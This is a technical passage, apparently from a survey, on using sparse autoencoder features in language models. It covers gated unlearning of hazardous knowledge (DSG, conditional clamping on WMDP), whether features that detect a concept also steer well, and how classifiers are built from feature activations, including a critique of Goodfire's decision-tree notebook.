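Unlearning experiments measure the value of a gate more directly. Unlearning means making a model behave as if it had never learned certain material, without weakening its other abilities. A common test is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and computer security. A perfect method would lower accuracy on these questions to 25%, the level of guessing, and leave MMLU accuracy unchanged.

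In 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy selected SAE features that fired often on hazardous biology papers and rarely on other text, and clamped each one to a negative value wherever it fired. Later papers call this static clamping, although it is conditional on whether the feature fires at each token. It doesn't depend on the text as a whole, so if a biology feature fires once in a history question, the method still pushes it far below zero.

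Static clamping had substantial side effects and did worse than RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which doesn't use SAEs. RMU retrains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text while keeping those on ordinary text nearly unchanged.

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues added a decision about the whole text. They tested their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 3. For the biology test, DSG uses one collection of scientific papers with content related to bioweapons and another of Wikipedia articles, which serve as examples of ordinary text.

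DSG first chooses features. For each feature j, it averages the squared activation over the tokens in each collection:

forget score(j) = average of f_j² over the hazardous text

retain score(j) = average of f_j² over the ordinary text

It divides the forget score by the retain score and keeps the 5% of features with the highest ratios. It then takes the 20 of these with the highest forget scores, which removes features that are specific to hazardous text but rarely fire. Squaring the activations gives strong ones more weight. For example, a feature that reaches 4 on one token in 100 has the same score, 0.16, as one that stays at 0.4 on every token.

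The squares come from a simple model of how a feature affects the output. Suppose the output shifts in proportion to the feature's activation and has random noise of a fixed size. Setting the feature to zero then changes the distribution of outputs by an amount proportional to f_j², with a constant that depends on how sensitive the output is to that feature. Dividing one score by the other cancels this constant, but ranking features by forget score, as DSG does, does not. A feature can therefore rank high because it fires strongly, even if it has little effect on the output.

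The next step is the gate. For a text x, DSG calculates the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires:

ρ(x) = (tokens with at least one selected feature active) / (all tokens in x)

DSG calculates ρ for the ordinary texts and sets the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of those values. If a new text's ρ is above τ, DSG clamps all 20 features to −500 at every token, including tokens where they were inactive. Otherwise it changes nothing.

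Here is an invented example with two selected features and a threshold of 0.2.

| Token | "Viruses" | "Cell culture" | Counts toward ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which | 0 | 0 | no |
| protein | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| lets | 0 | 0 | no |
| this | 0 | 0 | no |
| virus | 3.1 | 0 | yes |
| enter | 1.2 | 0 | yes |
| human | 0 | 0 | no |
| lung | 0 | 0.9 | yes |
| cells | 0.4 | 2.2 | yes |
| ? | 0 | 0 | no |

At least one of the two features fires on five of the ten tokens, so ρ is 0.5 and DSG clamps both features throughout. The token "cells" counts once even though both features fire there, and an activation of 3.1 at "virus" counts the same as one of 0.4 at "cells". In "My old laptop caught a virus and deleted two photos", the virus feature might fire on only one of the ten words. ρ would then be 0.1 and DSG would not clamp anything, whereas static clamping would still edit the activation at "virus".

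Dividing by length makes short and long texts comparable on average, but ρ still varies more in short ones. Suppose each token has an independent 10% chance of activating a selected feature by mistake. ρ would exceed the threshold of 0.2 on about 7% of ten-token questions and on almost no 200-token passages. A threshold set on long articles can therefore cause more false alarms on short questions. Muhamed and colleagues found that ρ is distributed differently on Wikipedia text and on MMLU questions, though a plain count of active tokens differed much more.

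### What the optimality proof assumes

The paper gives a proof, based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that thresholding ρ is optimal. By this lemma, the test that catches the most hazardous texts at a given false-positive rate is the one that flags the texts with the highest likelihood ratios. A text's likelihood ratio is its probability among hazardous texts divided by its probability among ordinary ones.

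The proof applies the lemma to DSG by assuming that the likelihood ratio depends only on ρ and never falls as ρ rises. This is a strong assumption, because it makes two texts with the same ρ equally suspicious, regardless of their words, which features fired or how strongly. In the example above, a question in which "virus" reached 3.1 would be no more suspicious than one in which it reached 0.1, if features fired on the same share of tokens in both. If activation strength carries further information, a classifier that uses it can do better than one that uses ρ alone.

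The proof also assumes the false-positive rate is known. DSG estimates it from Wikipedia articles, and the rate may differ on the questions people actually ask.

A second proof shows that DSG intervenes on fewer ordinary texts than static clamping of the same features, and on just as many hazardous ones, provided no hazardous text has a ρ above zero but at or below the threshold. Static clamping would intervene on any such text, but DSG would not.

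### How DSG compared with other methods

Muhamed and colleagues tried many settings for each method and reported the one with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. The methods all kept about 99% of that accuracy because the selection required it, and they differ in how much hazardous knowledge they could suppress within that limit.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, biology test | WMDP computer security | MMLU, security test |
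|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Static clamping | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |

The unmodified model scores 100% because the researchers counted only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. That left 522 of the 1,273 biology questions. The filter removes lucky guesses, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model lost something it reliably knew. It also makes these scores very different from ordinary WMDP scores, which count every question.

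The same filter left 305 MMLU questions for the biology test, so DSG's 99.34% means it got two wrong. Both were about human aging, the closest of the four subjects to biology. The other three subjects were history, geography and computer science, so the test has few harmless biology questions that might wrongly trigger a biology gate.

In a different test, MUSE, the unwanted and wanted texts are much more alike. In one part, the model had to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it knew from a fan encyclopedia about them. DSG reduced the score for knowledge of the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. In another part, both kinds of text were BBC news articles. The score on the unwanted articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, and the score on the wanted ones fell from 26.8 to 25.7. The gate can evidently separate closely related material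 when the unwanted texts are available for choosing features. DSG was less effective against word-for-word recall, which fell by about 44% in both parts.

DSG and static clamping also differ in how they select features and in the clamps they apply, so the researchers ran static clamping on features selected by DSG's method. Better selection alone lowered WMDP accuracy by 8% on average at equal clamp strengths. At strengths above 100, static clamping removed the hazardous knowledge effectively but also reduced MMLU accuracy. With the gate, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% and WMDP accuracy fell at least as far. This is the best evidence in these papers that deciding whether to clamp based on a whole text causes less damage than clamping at every token where a feature is active.

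Setting DSG's threshold below the 90th percentile of ordinary text did more damage to general knowledge, while setting it above the 95th let more hazardous questions through.

### Conditional clamping without a decision about the whole text

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) makes two smaller changes to static clamping. The first method, Clamp Prime, raises the trigger threshold slightly above zero, so very weak activations no longer cause a clamp. The paper says it does this because features are rarely at exactly zero, which is puzzling, since SAEs are designed to leave most features at zero.

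The second method, Refusal Clamp, uses one set of features to decide when to steer and a different feature to do the steering. If any of ten hazard features exceeds 0.05, it sets a single feature, labeled as refusal, to −500. The tests of both methods used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE at layer 7.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
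| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

These figures include every question, so the unmodified model starts at 58.6% instead of 100%. Both conditional methods suppressed more hazardous knowledge than RMU, but they also reduced general knowledge, and RMU did not. Khoriaty and colleagues score each method by multiplying the share of general knowledge kept by the share of hazardous knowledge removed, after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing. Refusal Clamp scores 0.82, RMU 0.81 and Clamp Prime 0.80. These differences are too small to rank the methods, and someone who cares more about general knowledge would choose RMU.

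Khoriaty and colleagues' table of best results leaves out static clamping, so it can't show how much damage the new conditions avoided. The comparison with RMU is also uneven, because RMU's training used Wikipedia text as the example of what to keep, whereas the features for clamping were chosen by contrasting dangerous and safe biology. They acknowledge that this probably favors their methods slightly on subjects such as human aging.

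They also attacked Refusal Clamp with optimized strings of characters meant to bring back the hazardous answers. With a clamp this strong active, the model produced gibberish. That is acceptable for a question about bioweapons, but a student with a harmless biology question would get it too if the trigger fired by mistake.

### How much of the gain comes from the gate?

DSG would have scored nearly the same with any edit that reduced the model to guessing when the gate opened. Suppose that the clamped model answers at random, with 25% accuracy, and that the model always answers correctly when the gate stays closed. A WMDP score of 29.64% then means that the gate missed about 6% of the hazardous questions, since 0.06 × 100% + 0.94 × 25% is about 29.5%. Under the same assumptions, two wrong answers out of 305 on MMLU mean that the gate opened on about 1% of those questions.

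RMU had no such gate in the comparison, so it changed the model for every question. The requirement to keep 99% of MMLU accuracy ruled out its more aggressive settings. A program could send texts with a high ρ to a model retrained with RMU and all other texts to the original. Damage to general knowledge would then matter only when the gate sent a harmless text to the retrained model, and RMU might well match DSG. Muhamed and colleagues didn't add the gate to any of their baselines without SAEs, so their comparison can't show that clamping SAE features is a better edit.

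Gates also help when no SAE is involved, as the earlier results for CAST and GAPS show. O'Brien and colleagues steered with an SAE feature, but most of the damage was removed by a gate that did not use one.

SAE directions have also not been shown conclusively to be better for steering than the alternatives. They did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a steering benchmark, although Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark underestimates them.

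An SAE's most distinctive contribution to conditional steering may therefore be its supply of ready-made triggers. Standard DSG doesn't depend on them, because it starts with hazardous and ordinary texts that could also have trained an activation probe. A variant of DSG makes more use of them. It searches existing feature labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and selects 20 relevant features for each, without using any hazardous text. With a suitable threshold, this variant still did better than RMU and static clamping.

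The researchers needed some labeled questions to find that threshold, however. They tried nine values of τ, and the best was 0.6 for biology and 0.2 for computer security. For computer security, a threshold of 0.6 would have required three times as many active tokens as the best setting.

Labeled examples may be harder to collect for other concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for features that indicate whether the code a model is writing is correct. A reliable feature could trigger steering only when a mistake is likely, which a text search could not do.

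## Is the feature that detects a concept also the one to steer with?

The pirate rule reads a whale feature and writes to a pirate feature. Khoriaty and colleagues' Refusal Clamp also reads some features and writes to a different one. Other rules use one feature for both. For example, someone who clamps a biology feature to zero assumes the feature that detects biology also makes the model write about it.

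SAE training gives little reason to expect this. It fits the encoder row to recognize a pattern and the decoder direction to rebuild the activation, and neither part of the loss measures the model's output. When a program adds αd to an activation, the later layers turn that push into a change in the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. For a small push, the change is roughly:

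change in logits ≈ α × J(h) d

J(h) is a matrix that describes how strongly each number in the activation affects each logit, given the rest of the text. The direction d is fixed after training, but J(h) changes with the context. The encoder row doesn't appear in the formula, so a feature that detects a concept very well can have almost no effect on the output when used for steering.

### How much a feature's effect varies

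In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature's effect depends on context. They used Gemma 2 2B with three SAEs of about 65,000 features each: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a nested design called Matryoshka. For each feature, they took up to 64 texts in which it was active, set the feature to zero, and recorded how the next-token logits changed. They then averaged the cosine similarity between these changes over all pairs of texts. An average near 1 means that removing the feature shifts the logits in nearly the same direction in every text.

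Few of the features that help the model recall which country a city is in had a single consistent direction of effect: 5 of 7,715 ReLU features, 14 of 1,167 TopK features and 6 of 1,750 Matryoshka features. Between 14% and 36% showed some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

Features that support operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, had a consistent direction even less often (3 of 239). Their effects vary with the right answer, since copying "apple" must raise different logits from copying "car". Even so, in a task where the model had to give the label that went with certain words, removing nine TopK features of this kind together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features of similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

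These counts probably overstate the problem for steering. A useful target needn't promote the same tokens everywhere, since a good pirate feature should favor "matey" in one place and "ye" in another. Hoang and colleagues also removed features instead of amplifying them, and they found no recognizable pattern for 62% of the ReLU features. Still, their results are a good reason not to trust a target tested on only a few prompts.

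### Detection and steering scores in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scored detection and steering separately for the same concepts. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31), with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. GPT-4o-mini generated 144 training examples for each concept, at a cost of under a cent per concept.

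In the detection task, each method scored about 72 new texts per concept. To make the task harder, some texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answered ten everyday instructions while each method steered it toward the concept. An LLM judge gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, the best of 14 strengths was chosen on five of the instructions, and the final score was calculated on the other five.

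| Method | How it works | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | LLM judge to detect, written instruction to steer | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trained edits to activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all weights (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small added weight matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
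| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Feature with the best AUROC on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Main direction of the differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | Direction along which activations with the concept vary most | 0.652 | 0.105 |
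| Activation probe | Linear classifier on raw activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Vector trained to make the example replies likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | Classifier that sees only which words occur | 0.914 | – |

The two SAE rows show most clearly that a feature can be better for detection without being better for steering. Choosing the feature using labeled examples, rather than the feature's own label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The activation probe, which doesn't use an SAE, has the same problem. It was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer.

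ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect a concept and steer toward it reasonably well if it is trained for both. ReFT-r1 detects a concept by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation and setting negative values to zero. During training, it adds that direction to the activations, scaled by the average of its highest detection scores, and adjusts the direction to make replies containing the concept more likely. ReFT-r1 won 81.8% of its steering comparisons with the labeled SAE feature, and difference in means won 58.7% of its comparisons with the same feature.

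A trigger usually has to find a rare concept, so Wu and colleagues also ran the test with 3,600 more texts that lacked the concept, which left it in about 1% of the texts. The F1 of the labeled SAE features fell from between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the layer, to between 0.24 and 0.32. Even the higher scores are unimpressive, because half the texts in the original test contained the concept, so flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67. The F1 of difference in means fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.71 and 0.79.

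Poor labels explain part of the SAE result. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base version, because none existed for the chat version. However, labels can't explain why SAE-A, which chose its features without them, was much better at detection but no better at steering.

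### Directions that take the output into account

In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) studied what a direction is made from, comparing methods on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. One task is to continue a sentence with "he" or "she".

Some steering methods build a direction from activations, as difference in means does. Others use gradients, which measure how a small change to the activations or the model's weights would affect the probability of a particular next token. A gradient therefore contains the information about later layers that SAE training lacks.

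They measured steering as the average shift, in percentage points, in the target token's probability across attempts to raise and lower it. They allowed only steering strengths that kept at least 99% of the model's score on ordinary text. SAE features had the smallest average effect of the main methods, at 5 points. Averaged activations detected concepts best, but averaged weight gradients steered most strongly. Averaged activation gradients steered about twice as strongly as averaged activations, although both methods change the activations in the same way.

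On the pronoun task in Gemma 2 2B, an activation probe scored a perfect 100 for detection, but steering with it shifted the probability by only 1.2 points. The direction from averaged weight gradients scored 99.8 for detection and shifted the probability by 43.9 points.

Timing is part of the reason. "She" and "he" can't be told apart from an activation until the word is in the text, but steering has to act before the model generates the word. When Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE features at the position just before the word, the average steering effect rose from 5 to 7.5 points and detection got worse in all ten models.

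Both figures come from features chosen for how well they distinguished the examples, so they don't show how well the best SAE features can steer. The test also covers only the next token, whereas a style or a refusal has to last a whole reply.

### Finding the features that steer

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes.

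Each feature gets an input score and an output score. Both use a list of tokens that the feature's decoder direction seems to favor, found by applying the model's final output step directly to that direction. The input score measures how well these tokens match the ones that activate the feature. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes them in the model's actual predictions. Few features scored high on both. Discarding features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective.

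A readable label is only weak evidence that a feature will steer well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability (how well a language model could predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it) and by AxBench steering score. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. Both scores are averages over many features, so we can infer little from them about any single feature.

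Wang and colleagues then proposed choosing features by how much they change the model's token confidence:

C = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k most likely next tokens)

The selection method runs the model once normally and once with a feature amplified, then ranks features by the absolute change in C. It needs no examples of the concept, and it improved steering scores by 52.52% on average compared with choosing features by output score. The rank correlation between interpretability and the improvement in steering was about zero. This is lower than the correlation before selection, but the two aren't directly comparable because only the second uses the improvement.

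Wang and colleagues treat a lower C as higher confidence, but C can be higher when the model is more certain. With k = 2, it is 0.69 for an even split between two tokens and 1.97 for a 98% to 2% split. This doesn't affect which features they choose, because they rank features by the size of the change in C and ignore its sign. A large change in C also doesn't show that the output moved toward the intended concept, since a feature that makes the output incoherent could cause one too. The researchers therefore tested steering with several groups of highly ranked features and kept the best group for each SAE. This selection may account for some of the improvement.

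Jørgensen and Hansen found a closer link between detection and steering. As labeled data, they used tagged posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and physics. For each tag with at least 50 posts, they used the share of a post's tokens at which a feature fires as a classifier. They scored each pair of feature and tag with an F1 adjusted as if the tag applied to one post in 1,000, which heavily penalizes false alarms. After discarding pairs with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best.

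On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Leaving out the output-score filter changed the results only modestly, so features chosen almost entirely as detectors were also good steering targets.

This is compatible with the SAE-A result, because AxBench required a feature for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and drop the rest. Some features evidently work for both detection and steering, but a developer with a particular concept in mind may not find one. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, and LoRA might have as well. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method.

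In one of their examples, with an alcohol feature raised, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The reply scored 1.5 out of 2. In another, with a China feature raised, the model was asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and wrote a guide to Beijing. That reply scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

### Steering with many features

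The target doesn't have to be a single feature. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, builds a steering vector from many features by comparing how often each one fires in two collections of text. One represents what the model writes before steering and the other what it should write. If a feature fires with probability p in one collection and q in the other, its divergence is:

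j = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here m is the average of p and q, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether a feature with firing probability p fires. The divergence is zero if the rates are equal, and it grows as it becomes easier to tell which collection a text came from by whether the feature fires. With logarithms to base 2, rates of 1% and 41% give 0.21, while rates of 30% and 70% give 0.12, although both pairs differ by 40 percentage points.

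The method searches for a weighted sum of decoder directions that minimizes the total divergence over all features. It runs each candidate sum through the encoder to estimate how every feature's firing rate would change, which accounts for overlap between directions. It adds one feature at a time and excludes those that would move the model too far from general text.

Morise tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B to ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. The prompt asked only for a question. At the best steering strength, an LLM judge classified more than 90% of the questions as the intended type for four of the seven types. On Gemma 2 9B, the method did better than a written instruction for five of the seven. This comparison favors steering somewhat, because Morise used the test results to pick the best strength for each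 type. The method also needed at least 10,000 example texts per type.

In a separate safety experiment, Morise examined the ten most influential features. Four fired on dangerous content or on phrases expressing compliance or refusal. The other six fired on phrases such as "Thank you for sharing", so a search of feature labels for "refusal" would probably have missed them.

In another of Morise's tests, steering at a single token had little effect on the model's internal state at the next token, so a program has to keep steering throughout the reply.

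### Choosing a trigger and a target

These results support choosing the two features separately and then testing them together.

1. Choose the trigger by how well it detects. Collect texts with and without the concept, including some that use the same words in another sense. Pick the feature and threshold on one part of the texts, then measure precision and recall on the rest, with the concept about as rare as it will be in use. A label search is a quick way to find candidates, but AxBench shows how poorly a feature can match its label.

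2. Choose the target by its measured effect on the output. Candidates can come from labels or from features that fire more often in the desired kind of reply. The output score or the change in token confidence can shorten the list. Then have the model write full replies at several strengths, and check both the intended behavior and the damage. O'Brien and colleagues chose their refusal feature by its measured effect. A written instruction that the program adds under the same condition is a useful baseline, since prompting beat every steering method in AxBench.

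3. Test the complete rule on new conversations. AxBench scores detection and steering separately, as do Drechsel and Herbold, so neither set of results shows how well a trigger and target work as a pair.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain the concept. The trigger has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the target produces the intended behavior in 60% of the replies it steers. The rule then steers 40 of the 50 relevant conversations, succeeds in 24 of them, and steers 19 others by mistake. A perfect trigger would raise the successes to 30 and a perfect target to 40, so the developer would gain more by improving the target. However, a better target would not reduce the 19 mistakes and might make them more noticeable.

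This calculation assumes that the target works equally well in every conversation. But a feature's effect depends on context, so the target may work better or worse in conversations where the trigger fired than on general test prompts. The 60% should therefore come from those conversations.

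## How is a classifier built from feature activations?

A conditional rule compares one or a few features with thresholds, which a developer usually sets by hand. A classifier can weigh many features together, and it gets the weights from labeled texts. Researchers build most SAE probes in roughly these steps:

1. Collect labeled texts and divide them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
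2. Run each text through the language model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Encode the activation at each token with that layer's SAE.
4. Pool each feature's values over the tokens, so that every text has one value per feature.
5. Optionally binarize the pooled values, which reduces each one to on or off.
6. Select features and fit a classifier on the training set.
7. Compare versions of the classifier on the validation set, and set the score above which it flags a text.
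8. Measure the finished classifier once on the test set.

For a text of 200 tokens, an SAE with 16,384 features produces about 3.3 million values. If 100 features are active at each token, only 20,000 of those values are above zero. Pooling reduces the 3.3 million values to 16,384, one per feature, regardless of the text's length.

### Pooling and binarizing

The table shows invented activations of a "profit" feature in three texts of six tokens each.

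| Text | Activation at each token | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong mention | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Weak activity throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mention at the end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Using only the last token takes the least compute, because the program encodes one activation per text. It works if attention has carried the relevant information to the end, but it misses features that fire only on the relevant word earlier in the text. It also makes the classifier sensitive to how texts end. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature fired mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a period, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

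The maximum captures a strong mention anywhere in the text but doesn't reflect repetition, and a feature has more chances to fire by mistake in a long text. The mean is the same for the first two texts, and it dilutes brief mentions, as in the whale example.

Summing a feature's activations across a text keeps the full contribution of a brief mention, but the sum tends to grow with the text's length. In document search, *Latent Terms* (2026) reports slightly better results from sums of SAE features than from maximums, and suggests that repeated weak activations carry useful evidence. Both the sum and the mean are worth checking when texts differ in length. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) checks both for prompts with and without an added reminder.

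The best way to pool activations across tokens depends on the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares ways of pooling raw activations to detect environmental, social and governance topics. Using the last token worked best for environmental topics, and taking the maximum worked best for the other two. The pooling method should be the same in training and in use. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted to last-token activations always detected concepts less well when the researchers scored every token and took the maximum.

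Binarizing puts all features on the same scale and makes the classifier's inputs easier to read, but it discards how strongly each feature fired. If "on" means that the feature fired anywhere, all three texts in the table become identical. A developer can keep some of the lost information by asking more than one yes-or-no question about each feature. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) records whether each feature fires at the last token, anywhere in the text, and at least twice. Of the features that its method selected, 61% were based on one of the two whole-text questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarizing didn't significantly help their probes, which read only the last token.

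### Selecting features

With 16,384 features and a few hundred texts, a classifier can fit the training labels perfectly by using coincidences. Many researchers therefore keep only the top features by difference in average pooled value x:

difference for feature j = | average x_j with the concept − average x_j without it |

Kantamneni and colleagues kept the top 16 features for probes that were easy to read, or the top 128 for better performance. If the features are binarized, each one's score is the difference between its firing rates in texts with and without the concept. A feature that fires in 60% of texts with the concept and 10% of texts without it scores 0.5.

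The formula scores each feature separately, so the highest-ranked ones may all carry the same information. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) predicts when GPT-2 Small will fail at the simple task of naming the person who receives something in a sentence. One feature gave an AUROC of 0.839, and the top ten gave 0.837. The top 50 gave 0.920, close to the 0.933 from all 24,576 features.

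A developer can also train a new SAE for the task. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) trains an SAE and a classifier together, using only the activation at the token just before the label. The classifier has to reproduce the language model's own decisions from a small subset of the features, which encourages the SAE to represent task-relevant concepts in that subset. This takes roughly 10,000 to 100,000 example sentences, and the developer can't use the ready-made features and labels of a public SAE.

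### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest classifier flags a text when one feature's pooled value exceeds a threshold. It is easy to check, but it can't be better than the best available feature.

A sparse logistic regression adds up evidence from several features:

s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_k x_k

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training chooses the weights β to make the correct labels likely, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty, called L1, sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose β₀ is −0.5, "acquisition" has weight 1.5 and "layoffs" has weight −1. A news item with values of 2 and 1 for these features gets s = −0.5 + 3 − 1 = 1.5, which gives an 82% probability of being good news. Because s is a sum, we can see that "acquisition" raised it by 3 and "layoffs" lowered it by 1.

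However, a weighted sum can't represent every combination of features. For example, one feature might activate on losses and another on falling numbers. "Profits rose" activates neither feature and "losses fell" activates both, but each is good news. "Profits fell" and "losses rose" each activate one feature and are bad news, so no pair of weights classifies all four phrases correctly.

A decision tree checks one feature activation against a threshold at a time, and each result can determine what it checks next. A small tree is easy to draw as a flowchart. But *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) warns that single trees are unstable, so changing a few training texts can produce a quite different tree. A random forest is more stable because it trains many trees on random samples of the texts and features and combines their answers, but it takes more computation to run and can't be read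 as one flowchart. Spanioli and David's method instead represents the whole classifier as a short logical rule.

### Goodfire's decision trees for financial news

Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features*, an example code notebook for Ember, classifies news as good or bad for investors. It uses Llama 3 8B and a public collection of financial texts labeled positive, negative or neutral. Its decision trees use only the positive and negative texts.

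The code first looks for candidate features. It takes 100 positive and 100 negative texts, puts each after the question "Is the following good or bad news for investors?", and adds the correct answer. Ember then returns the features that differ most between the two groups, which gives 85 candidates. Some of them may respond to the answer words "good" and "bad" and have little to do with the news.

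Next, the code measures the 85 features on 150 positive and 150 negative texts, this time without the answers. It doesn't specify a pooling method. Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, which documents a later version, gives the default as the number of tokens at which a feature is active. The code randomly splits the 300 texts into equal training and test halves. It then fits a tree to each feature, each of the 3,570 pairs and each of the 98,770 triples, and for each size keeps the tree with the highest F1 on the test half.

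The notebook prints the labels and scores below. The counts in the last two columns follow from those scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good news and the share of bad news that the tree classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Features in the winning tree | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Good news right | Bad news right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ending or terminating relationships, employment, or accounts" | 0.69 | 0.58 | 71 of 72 | 14 of 78 |
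| "Company announces new business deal or acquisition"; "Evaluative language indicating positive or negative assessment" | 0.72 | 0.70 | 57 of 72 | 48 of 78 |
| "Currency symbols and abbreviations"; "Ending or terminating relationships, employment, or accounts"; "Suppressed or internalized negative emotions" | 0.73 | 0.69 | 64 of 72 | 38 of 78 |

The one-feature tree classifies almost every text as good news. Its F1 looks respectable because the code treats good news as the class to detect, and F1 does not count correctly identified bad news. Classifying every text as good news would give an F1 of 0.65. This also explains how the three-feature tree could have a higher F1 but a lower balanced accuracy than the best pair.

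All these scores are biased upward, because the code picked each winner by its score on the test texts. If the trees for all 98,770 feature triples guessed independently at random, each would get 75 of 150 texts right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, and the best would get about 102 right. The winning three-feature tree also got 102 right.

That comparison overstates how well the tree could have done by luck. The triples share features, and many make nearly the same predictions, so the search had fewer than 98,770 independent chances. The best pair got 105 right, somewhat more than the 97 or so expected from the luckiest of 3,570 classifiers that guess by coin flip. The features probably carry some information about the news, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

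There is a second leak, because the 100 texts per class that produced the candidates are among the 150 per class that the code later split in half. On average, about 100 of the 150 test texts had therefore already helped to choose the features. Picking the winner on other texts would not have fixed this leak.

Some of the chosen features also seem incidental to the task. Companies can report both profits and losses in euros, so "Currency symbols and abbreviations" should do little to distinguish the two. According to a comment in the notebook, the feature may go with more precise numbers, which may be more common in one class of this dataset. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best single feature for recognizing headlines from Barack Obama's presidency (AUROC 0.782) had a label about strings of numbers and mathematical notation.

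In its launch post for Ember, Goodfire cites 75% accuracy for a three-feature tree built with Llama 3.1 8B. The tree's features are more plausible: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The post refers readers to the notebook for the implementation, so Goodfire may have chosen this tree in the same way, in which case the 75% is optimistic too. Goodfire later described such trees as "highly accurate and interpretable" on a documentation page, but the notebook's scores don't support that description.

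### A correct split

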